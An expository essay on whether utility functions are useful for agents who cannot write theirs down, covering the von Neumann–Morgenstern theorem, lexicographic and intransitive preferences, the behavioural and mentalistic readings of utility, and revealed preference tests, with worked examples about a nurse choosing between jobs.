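# Whether utility is a useful concept for agents whose utility function cannot be written down

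## What a utility function is and why one may be impossible to write down

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such functions to model almost anything that chooses, from shoppers and firms to animals and computer programs, but few of these agents come with the function written out. For example, a nurse might be choosing between a ward post in her home town, a better-paid clinic job in a city she does not know, and staying in her present job. She prefers the ward to the clinic and the clinic to her present job, but she could not say how many units of utility the clinic is worth to her. She lacks an explicit utility function, meaning one that someone has written down or that the agent stores and consults when it decides.

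The concept of utility might help to describe what an agent like her wants, to predict what she will do, or to set a standard that her choices ought to meet. Its usefulness depends largely on why no utility function can be written down for her, and understanding the possible reasons requires knowing where the numbers in a utility function come from.

### Reading numbers off preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats a preference as a judgement that one option is more desirable or choice-worthy than another, though some economists identify preference with the choice itself. The notation X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Indifference, X ~ Y, means that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold.

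An ordinal utility function represents only an agent's ranking of options: u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. If the nurse prefers the ward (A) to the clinic (B) and the clinic to the present job (C), the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking as well as 100, 2, −8 do. Such a function exists for any finite set of options that an agent ranks completely and without cycles. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, construct one by assigning 1 to the least preferred options, setting those aside, assigning 2 to the least preferred of the rest, and so on.

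A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare options that involve chance. Suppose a red ticket gives even chances of outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and a blue ticket gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so red looks better. But the 5 only marks an outcome as the highest ranked, and 10 would mark it just as well. Replacing 5 with 10 raises blue's average to 5, so blue looks better. Early in the twentieth century, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that people should stop talking about numerical amounts of utility. Frank Ramsey found a way around this problem in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They looked at how the agent chooses between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities.

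The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the procedure step by step. For the nurse, we set u(A) = 1 for the ward, the best of her three outcomes, and u(C) = 0 for her present job, the worst. We then offer her a choice between the clinic (B) for certain and a lottery that gives the ward with probability p and her present job otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is near 1 and the clinic when p is near 0, and at some point in between she is indifferent. Suppose that point is p = 0.7. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so this lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since she is indifferent between the lottery and the clinic, u(B) = 0.7.

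The same method works for outcomes beyond either end of the scale. If she is indifferent between the ward for certain and an even chance of a dream job D or her present job, then 1 = 0.5 × u(D), so u(D) = 2. If she is indifferent between her present job and a lottery with a 0.2 chance of unemployment and a 0.8 chance of the ward, then 0 = 0.2 × u(unemployment) + 0.8, so u(unemployment) = −4.

Only the zero and the unit were arbitrary here. If we had given the present job 10 and the ward 30, the clinic would have to get 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24, which is still seven tenths of the way from the present job to the ward. The new numbers are 20 times the old ones plus 10, and any two utility functions that fit the same preferences over lotteries are related in this way, by u′ = au + b with a positive. Changing from one to the other multiplies every expected utility by a and adds b, so it never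 alters which lottery comes out ahead. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C is meaningless, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales. The numbers also can't be compared between people, since two nurses could agree on every lottery even if one found her present job a torment and the other found it merely dull.

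### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The procedure assumes that the nurse ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is exactly what an ordinalist would not accept. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that all measurement of hidden quantities works this way: we assume some link between the quantity and what we can observe, then use the observations to infer the quantity. The procedure also fails if an agent ranks B between A and C but prefers B to every lottery over A and C, because then no value of p makes the agent indifferent between B and the lottery.

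Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly when it succeeds. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
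- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. A result of this form is called a representation theorem.

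The axioms are enough because they let the nurse reduce every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, which she wants to be as high as possible. Given the other three axioms, continuity ensures that each outcome has its own point of indifference, like her 0.7 for the clinic. Independence then lets her replace an outcome in a lottery with a gamble she considers equally good. For example, a lottery might give even chances of the ward and the clinic. She considers the clinic as good as a 0.7 chance of the ward with her present job otherwise, so she can replace the clinic with that gamble and be no better or worse off. The result is a lottery over the ward and her present job alone, in which the ward has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. This is also the expected utility of the original lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a version of the proof for the Lean 4 proof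 checker, so the mathematics is secure, but the proof does not establish whether a given agent meets the axioms.

### A function that exists but is out of reach

When people say that an agent's utility function cannot be written down, they may mean any of five things. The mildest is that nobody has found it yet. If the nurse's preferences satisfy the axioms, she already has a utility function, just as she has a blood pressure before anyone measures it. The decision theorist James Joyce, quoted by Lopez-Wild in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, writes that the decision maker "does not need to have a concept of utility at all". With eight possible jobs, fixing the utilities of the best and worst leaves six to find, each from one point of indifference. With infinitely many outcomes, the function is harder to find because, as Lopez-Wild stresses, the classical theorem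 guarantees that it exists but does not in general supply a method for finding it.

Sometimes the function would be too long to write down. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a flat by listing its attributes (40 square metres, central, £500 a month). With so few attributes, a table giving a utility for each possible list is manageable. But if twenty attributes of a job matter to the nurse and each comes in five grades, there are about 95 trillion possible lists. David Lewis thought it very unlikely that any real person could store utility and probability functions with as much information as his theory required.

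Scoring each attribute separately and adding the scores would take a hundred numbers instead of 95 trillion, but an exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein shows that this does not always work. Someone prefers five rooms on floor 12 to four rooms on floor 20, four rooms on floor 5 to two rooms on floor 12, and two rooms on floor 20 to five rooms on floor 5. These preferences contain no cycle, so an ordinal utility function fits them. If each flat's utility were a score for its rooms plus a score for its floor, the three preferred flats would have a higher total than the three rejected ones. But the totals must be equal, because both contain the scores for two, four and five rooms and for floors 5, 12 and 20. The value of an extra room depends on the floor, and a shorter formula has to allow for that.

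A utility function may also exist even though no program computes it. A program is a finite text, so all possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions on an infinite set of outcomes to number this way. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, proved that if some program can confirm each of an agent's strict preferences between bundles of goods, then some program computes a utility function for that agent. Lopez-Wild has a similar result for lotteries. An agent therefore lacks a computable utility function only if its preferences are uncomputable, and Lopez-Wild thinks people, other animals and algorithms are most likely all computable agents.

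### When there is no function to find

More fundamentally, the preferences may break an axiom, so that no assignment of numbers fits them. The classic example, from Gérard Debreu in 1954, is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose the nurse ranks jobs by safety and looks at pay only to break ties. Let each job be a pair (x, y), where x is safety, y is pay, and both can be any real number. Her preferences are complete and transitive. Now suppose some function u represented them.

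For every level of safety x, she prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is an interval between the two numbers. If x′ is safer than x, she prefers even (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the interval for x′ lies wholly above the interval for x, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), because there is one between any two real numbers. So every real number x would have a different rational number. This is impossible because the real numbers, unlike the rational numbers, cannot be put in a list, so u does not exist.

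The proof depends on a continuum of safety levels. Dean shows in *Utility Maximization 2* that complete and transitive preferences always have an ordinal utility function when the options can be listed, even in an infinite list. Amounts of pay can be listed, for example, because nurses are paid in whole cents. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. In a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, with rows numbered from the front and columns from the left, the formula 50 × row − column + 1 represents this lexicographic preference.

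The same difficulty arises with lotteries, even when there are only three outcomes. A person might prefer being alive with an extra $10 to being alive without it, prefer either to death, and refuse any risk of death, however small, for the sake of $10. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and death has utility 0. The person prefers being alive without the $10 to every lottery between those two outcomes, even one with a 0.999999 chance of the best outcome, so its utility cannot be below 1. It cannot be 1 or more either, because the person strictly prefers having the $10. These preferences violate the continuity axiom. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* represents preferences of this kind with a list of expected utilities, compared in order, instead of a single number. Many people would say that they feel this way about death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes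 that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

Independence fails more often, and in people who seem sensible. In a version of Maurice Allais's paradox from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. In one choice, the options are $2,400 for certain or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain money. In another choice, the options are $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. With u($0) set to 0, taking the certain money means that u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500). Choosing the $2,500 in the second case means the reverse, so no utilities for the sums of money can fit both choices.

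*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it outright to either child. No utility function over the outcomes "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" can represent this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of their utilities, and an average cannot be higher than both numbers. Counting "Ben gets it after a fair toss" as a separate outcome would remove the problem, but the function would then be defined over a different set of outcomes.

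Transitivity can fail when an agent has several criteria and no fixed way of trading them off. Suppose the nurse ranks three jobs A, B, C by pay, B, C, A by interest and C, A, B by location. If she prefers whichever job wins on two criteria out of three, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. Philosophers often argue that she ought to change her preferences because someone could use her as a money pump, by offering a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that leave her worse off by her own preferences. An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that may persist even when one of them is slightly improved.

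### Preferences that will not hold still

All of this assumes a definite set of preferences to test against the axioms, which may not exist. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that asks people to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, making 36 comparisons. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15 per cent gave fully transitive answers. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent on a triple in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris at the same price, with the details in a different order. Almost all of them said they were indifferent between those two, but they ranked them differently against the third.

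The questionnaire was long and tiring, and the authors remark that people who notice their own intransitivities tend to be embarrassed and change their minds. Someone whose answer depends on whether the hotel or the food comes first on the page may have no settled preference for the numbers to represent, rather than a preference that violates the axioms.

Context can also shift preferences for a reason. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, yet he would choose the mountains over home because staying home would then be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle. But "staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains" is arguably a different option from "staying at home when he could have gone to Rome", and if Maurice sees them as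 different, he has four options and no cycle. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in this way, arguing that the description of an option should include whatever in the context makes a difference to the agent. A utility function for Maurice may then exist, but nobody could write it down from a list of destinations alone.

### Describing, predicting and setting a standard

Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to "explain, predict, and prescribe" choices. Not being able to write down the utility function hampers some of these uses more than others.

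Describing an agent's preferences is the least demanding use of a utility function. It requires only that the preferences have the right structure, even if nobody, including the agent, can produce the numbers. The formula for the cinema-goer's seats sums up 1,999,000 pairwise comparisons in one line, even if she has never heard of it. The preferences of the Allais chooser and the mother with her coin have no such summary unless we change the list of outcomes.

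To predict what the nurse will do with a new offer, a forecaster also needs a utility function, or a rough substitute, and the nurse's preferences must stay the same between the measurement and the choice. The function does not have to correspond to anything in her head. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, held that the theory should be judged by whether it predicts the relevant class of decisions accurately enough, whatever people say or think about how they decide. By that test, a utility function might be worth using even for an agent who occasionally breaks an axiom. But a function that left out the order of the details would fail to predict the choices of a holidaymaker who responds to that order.

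How utility sets a standard depends on whether utilities or preferences are basic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes the two cases. If utilities are basic, "maximise expected utility" is advice about what to prefer, and the nurse cannot follow it until she knows her utilities. If preferences are basic and utilities only represent them, the advice reduces to "have preferences that satisfy the axioms". This version doesn't settle whether she should take the clinic job. It does require an Allais chooser to give up at least one of two preferences, though it doesn't determine which. Nobody needs a utility function to apply this advice, since the axioms concern preferences alone, and the only people with anything to correct are those for whom no utility function exists.

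## Whether utility describes a mind or only its choices

Suppose a utility function that gives 0.7 to the clinic fits every choice the nurse makes. On the behavioural reading, her preference for the clinic over her present job is just the fact that she chooses it, or would if she had the chance, and the utility function is a compact record of such facts. On the mentalistic reading, her preferences are states of mind that help to cause her choices, and the numbers measure those states. The 0.7 might then measure how strongly she wants the clinic job. Okasha (2015) observes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically take the mentalistic view and economists the behavioural one.

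The mentalist and behavioural readings differ when someone choosing between two jobs ticks the wrong box on an application form. A mentalist can say that she preferred the other job and made a mistake. On the behavioural reading, her utility function has to fit this choice too, unless her other choices give some reason to set it aside.

The behavioural reading never required the agent to have a utility function, so the lack of a written one does it no harm. Inconsistent choices are a problem for it, because there may be no utility function that summarises them. Proponents of the mentalistic reading can attribute some inconsistency to inattention or weakness of will, but they have to explain what the utility numbers measure in someone who neither stores nor consults them.

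### The expert billiard player

Friedman and Savage answered this difficulty in 1948 by comparing people who choose between risks to an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the balls' paths, judges the angles by eye and calculates instantly. He does no such geometry, but he would not be an expert unless he could somehow find roughly the shots that the formulas would give. Friedman and Savage wrote that people likewise "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". Such a theory is an as-if model, which describes what an agent does without claiming that the agent does the model's calculation.

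The comparison depends on the player being an expert. We already know that he pots the balls, so we know that his shots are close to the geometrically correct ones. We have no comparable evidence in advance that the nurse's choices come close to maximising anything.

Critics also object that as-if models predict without explaining. The geometry doesn't explain why the player misses more often in a dim room, whereas an account of his eyesight might. The behavioural economists Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein hold that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the actual causes of behaviour. Many in their field favour cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give distorted weights to probabilities. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues drop maximisation and model people as following simple rules, or heuristics.

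One of these rules, the priority heuristic, has three steps for choices between gains. The chooser first compares the worst payoffs and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff on offer, takes the option with the better one. Otherwise the chooser compares the chances of the worst payoffs and, if they differ by at least ten percentage points, takes the option with the smaller chance. If neither difference is large enough, the chooser takes the option with the bigger best payoff. The rule reproduces the Allais choices, which no utility function over sums of money can fit. It selects the certain $2,400 over a gamble that might pay nothing. Between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, the worst payoff is nothing either way and its chances differ by only one percentage point, so the rule selects the $2,500.

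But a rule can fit people's choices without being the rule they use. To follow cumulative prospect theory literally, someone would have to sort the outcomes from worst to best, transform the cumulative probabilities, take the differences between successive results, multiply each difference by the value of its outcome and add the products. The priority heuristic requires much less calculation, but someone would still have to work out a tenth of the largest prize and make the comparisons in a fixed order. If people do none of this, even unconsciously, then behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too, and the lack of a mechanism is an objection to all of them. The competing models then have to be judged by their predictions, and expected utility does not always predict best. This reply also doesn't show that as-if models explain anything.

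### Economics without psychology

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend an especially strict behavioural reading. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms and say that a person prefers x to y if and only if the person would choose x over y given the opportunity. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) find three claims in the essay: that only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that economists should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

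Gul and Pesendorfer's best argument is that evidence can refute a theory only if it bears on what the theory is about. If "the nurse prefers the clinic" means only that she would choose it, a brain scan showing that the prospect gives her no pleasure does not contradict it. A post on Econlib (2006) calls this principle perfectly sensible, since a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. They do allow psychology to suggest theories, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out. Don Ross, whose defence of them Moscati reviews, adds that economics is mainly about markets, where the quirks of individuals can be ignored. That may be true of the market for nurses, but it is little help in understanding a particular nurse.

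Identifying preference with choice causes problems even within economics. The nurse might turn down the clinic because she dislikes it or because she wrongly believes it is about to close, so her refusal does not by itself show what she prefers. Game theorists also need each player to have preferences between outcomes that the player cannot choose, because those outcomes depend partly on what the other players do. *How mindless is standard economics really?* claims more generally that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

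Dietrich and List reject all three of Gul and Pesendorfer's claims. They point out that an archaeologist's evidence consists of broken pots, but archaeological theories are about how people lived. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody observes directly, because the best theories of what we do observe require them, and Dietrich and List would accept preferences and beliefs on the same grounds. This doesn't require finding a utility function in the nurse's neurons, because they regard the mind as a higher level of description than the brain, and they oppose replacing explanations that cite beliefs and preferences with ones that cite brain processes. A mentalist can think of the nurse's preferences as similar to the temperature of a gas, which exists even though no single molecule has one.

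Mentalists can also use choices as evidence. Dietrich and List think mentalism is compatible with the claim that we learn about preferences from choices. They distinguish this from the behaviourist claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice.

Moscati objects that under Dietrich and List's argument, anything the best theory refers to counts as real, and that economists disagree about which theory is best. Preferences appear in expected utility theory and prospect theory but not in Gigerenzer's heuristics. Dietrich and List partly concede the point about utility, since they say only research can settle whether people maximise a single function or follow a more complicated system of constraints. So even if the nurse's preferences are as real as electrons, it doesn't follow that a utility function describes them.

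### What explains a cup of coffee

Many philosophers prefer the mentalistic reading because they want decision theory to explain choices in the everyday way, by citing what someone wanted and believed. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, shares that aim but argues that the behavioural reading serves it better.

When someone drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes the mug contains some, her desire is simply to drink some coffee. The preferences in a decision-theoretic model are about much more detailed outcomes because, as with Maurice's holidays, the description of an outcome must include whatever matters to the agent. The model therefore needs, for example, a preference for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma thinks it implausible that people have such specific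 attitudes whenever they choose, even when they choose deliberately and for a reason.

On the behavioural reading, a person's detailed preferences record only what she would choose, so nobody has to find them in her mind. We explain her choices afterwards by inferring simpler attitudes from their pattern. If she takes coffee over tea on most mornings but leaves the last cup when her flatmate has had none, we can infer that she likes coffee and cares about her flatmate.

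Thoma also values the behavioural reading because it applies widely. People choose by habit, on impulse or after long thought, and researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. A model that leaves open what produces the choices can cover all these cases, provided the choices are consistent. Francesco Guala, another philosopher whom Moscati discusses, treats preferences as dispositions to choose, a view that applies similarly widely. These dispositions have mainly psychological causes in people, but other causes in committees, jellyfish and robots.

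Thoma accepts that a model must describe the options in a way that matches the agent's own beliefs about them, so even an account of utility based on choices must assume some psychology before the first choice. She also grants that studying the agent's mind might be worthwhile when choices systematically break the axioms. Moscati takes this to show that the dispute is really about the advantages and disadvantages of doing so. Thoma's argument allows that the desire for coffee is a real state of mind, but it removes the reason for thinking that the utility function is one.

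### Which reading gives better advice

Okasha prefers the mentalistic reading of utility when we use decision theory to describe people, but he argues that the behavioural reading is indispensable when we use it to work out what they ought to do.

Attitudes to risk give one reason why a norm might need the behavioural reading. If the nurse's utilities measure how strongly she desires each outcome, she could ask why she should rank gambles by the average strength of desire for their outcomes rather than give extra weight to the worst one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't answer this question, because its utilities come from her preferences between gambles and need not match her strengths of desire. If utilities merely represent preferences, the question doesn't arise, because the advice is then only to keep to the axioms, which can be defended one at a time.

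If utility only describes an agent's choices, it can give the agent little advice. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the argument that utility of this kind has too little normative force, because it cannot restrict choices in new situations. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) gives an example. Jones has a glass of aged single malt, and drinking it has the highest expected utility by his real beliefs and desires, but he pours it down the sink. He has broken no axiom as long as his preferences match those of some possible expected-utility maximiser with puritanical tastes. Anyone who thinks Jones has made a mistake needs utilities that are independent of what he chooses.

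### What a representation theorem reveals

The mentalist might hope to get such utilities from the mathematics. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a theorem Savage published in 1954 derives both a probability function and a utility function from preferences between acts whose results depend on uncertain events. These functions need not be the agent's beliefs and desires, though the mentalist might read them that way.

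Meacham and Weisberg argue that an agent need not have the probabilities and utilities it can be represented as having. A bank's cash machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while leaving his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Savage's theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although his beliefs and desires are now Moriarty's.

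Reading the theorem as a description of human minds requires an added assumption about psychology, and Meacham and Weisberg test several versions of it. The boldest is that real people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting probability and utility functions describe their actual beliefs and desires. But many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill and won't do so to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could still claim that they maximise utility by supposing that they especially enjoy a bargain on groceries. If utility includes every impulse and bias in this way, though, it is only whatever part of a preference belief doesn't account for.

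A weaker assumption is that the functions are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, including cumulative prospect theory, approximate human preferences better at the same level of abstraction. What expected utility gets roughly right was already common sense, such as that people will bet more on what they are surer of. This reply depends on facts about people, so it would not apply to an agent whose choices were described better by expected utility than by any rival theory.

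A still weaker claim is that the functions would describe our beliefs and desires if our preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg answer that nobody has evidence about the psychology of people with such preferences. One could instead define "belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem produces. This makes the claim true by definition, but leaves no reason to think it concerns the beliefs and desires we set out to describe. It also makes the norm of maximising utility trivial, because everyone who has utilities in this sense maximises them automatically.

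### Rival representations of the same preferences

Even perfectly consistent preferences can be represented in more than one way. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the preferences of an agent who maximises expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities.

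Suppose the nurse's 0.7 for the clinic is itself an average. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will like the city, in which case the job is worth 1, and a 0.6 chance that she won't, in which case it is worth 0.5. The expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Suppose we replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so that 0.4 becomes 4.6 and 0.6 becomes 6.4. We then multiply each new number by the corresponding utility, subtract that utility and add up the results, which gives (4.6 × 1 − 1) + (6.4 × 0.5 − 0.5) = 6.3. Under this rule, every option's score is nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

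These new numbers might be just the old beliefs on another scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* also describes a representation that is harder to explain that way, in which the utility of an outcome depends on the circumstances in which it occurs. Suppose the nurse's confidence that she will like the city is 0.8 instead of 0.4. If we also halve the utility of every outcome where she likes the city and triple the utility of every outcome where she doesn't, the clinic's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5, which is 0.7 as before. The other options also keep their old values. The same choices therefore fit both a nurse who expects to like the city and one who expects to dislike it. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only because it requires an outcome to have the same utility in all circumstances.

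Someone who takes the behavioural reading can treat all of these as equivalent summaries of one set of preferences, but a mentalist has to decide which differences between them are real. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a view on which Zynda's representation and the standard one describe the same mind, while the nurse who expects to like the city has a different psychology from the nurse who does not. Zynda himself treats only the order of a person's degrees of belief as real, so it can be a fact that she thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much, because how much more likely one thing seems than another can affect how long a person hesitates before betting on it.

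### Working out a mind from physical facts

David Lewis and Donald Davidson used representation theorems for a still more ambitious purpose. They imagined a radical interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, including how she is disposed to behave, but at first knows nothing about what she believes, wants or means. If the interpreter could work out her mental states by observing her choices and applying decision theory, the physical facts would settle the mental ones. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that every existing theorem is inadequate for radical interpretation in at least one of three ways.

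Some theorems leave too many interpretations open. Lewis and Davidson relied on a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns both a probability and a desirability to each proposition. Preferences in this theory fix the product of the two but not each factor. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman called Karla who considers two propositions. One is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and the other is the same but with snow in Copenhagen. Suppose the London proposition has probability 0.30 and desirability 0.40, and the Copenhagen one has 0.35 and 0.10. Her preferences could equally fit probability 0.40 and desirability 0.30 for London, and about 0.38 and 0.09 for Copenhagen. The products are the same and she still prefers the London proposition, but it is now more probable than the Copenhagen one instead of less. Karla may have a definite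 opinion about which is more likely, but her choices do not reveal it.

Other theorems assume too much about an agent's preferences. Savage's theorem fixes the probabilities by requiring preferences over acts that no one could perform. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must still have a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Ordinary agents do not come close to having all the preferences Savage requires, and an interpreter could not offer Karla such an act to see whether she takes it.

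The remaining theorems need information that the interpreter cannot get. James Joyce adds a separate comparison of which things the agent is more confident in. This fixes the probabilities, but the interpreter cannot observe it in the agent's choices. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but cannot offer her a choice between the conditionals.

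Lewis would have replied that if interpretations still disagree this badly, we have not yet found all the constraints on interpretation. A better theorem might supply a missing constraint, although Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see little hope of this. People who already share a language with Karla can learn what she believes much more easily, because they can ask her where she thinks it is likelier to snow. Her answer is evidence about her mind beyond her choices among the options.

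### What each reading has to show

Someone who takes the behavioural reading of an agent that stores no utility function has to show that its choices are regular enough to summarise. They must describe the options in advance, because almost any behaviour maximises something if the options can be redescribed freely. The choices must then at least approximately pass a consistency test, such as the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A function fitted to some of the choices should also predict others better than a simple rule such as "she always takes the best-paid job". If it does, it is useful for prediction, whether the agent is a nurse, a pigeon or a committee.

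The mentalistic reading needs evidence beyond the agent's choices. Something in the agent must play the role that the theory gives to utility, though it need not be a stored number, and the evidence must favour one assignment of beliefs and desires over rivals that fit the same choices. If the nurse's 0.7 measures how much she wants the clinic job, it should show up outside her choices between jobs. She should hesitate longer over an offer with a utility of 0.69 than over one with 0.3, and losing the clinic job to another applicant should disappoint her less than losing the ward job.

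## Inferring utility from choices

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study what consumers prefer without asking them. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase is evidence that she prefers the one she bought. Economists call this a revealed preference. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that a shopper who reveals a preference for one basket over another never reveal the opposite preference. He left open whether every shopper who obeys it has a utility function. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom in 1950 to cover longer chains of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, treats Afriat's theorem as the culmination of this line of work.

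### A test for cycles

Suppose the nurse spends £10 a week on rice and beans. Let x_t be the kilos of each food she buys in week t, and let p_t be that week's prices. Multiplying each quantity in x_s by its price in week t and adding up gives p_t·x_s, which is what the basket from week s would have cost in week t. If this is no more than she spent in week t, she could have bought x_s, so her purchase reveals that x_t is at least as good for her as x_s. If x_s would have cost strictly less, x_t must be strictly better, because she could have bought x_s and used the change to buy a little more of something.

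That last step assumes that she would always like a little more of something. Without such an assumption there is nothing to test, because a utility function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles. It forbids any chain of purchases in which each is revealed at least as good as the next, and the last is revealed strictly better than the first. Here are two pairs of purchases to test, with rice listed before beans:

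| | Prices | Purchase | Amount spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, week 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | £10 | £11 |
| Passing, week 2 | (2, 1) | (3, 4) | £10 | £11 |
| Failing, week 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | £10 | £8 |
| Failing, week 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | £10 | £8 |

In the passing pair, she could not afford either basket in the week when she bought the other, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them and there is no cycle. In the failing pair, each purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket she bought over the other one, so a utility function would have to give (2, 4) both a higher and a lower number than (4, 2). GARP is a pass-or-fail test, but efficiency indices measure how bad a failure is. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) explains these indices.

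Comparing purchases in pairs is enough to find contradictions when there are two goods, but not when there are three or more. Suppose the nurse has £2 to spend each week. In the first week she buys a kilo of rice when rice costs £2, beans £1 and lentils £3. In the second she buys a kilo of beans when beans cost £2, lentils £1 and rice £3. In the third she buys a kilo of lentils when lentils cost £2, rice £1 and beans £3. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they reveal that she prefers rice to beans, beans to lentils and lentils to rice.

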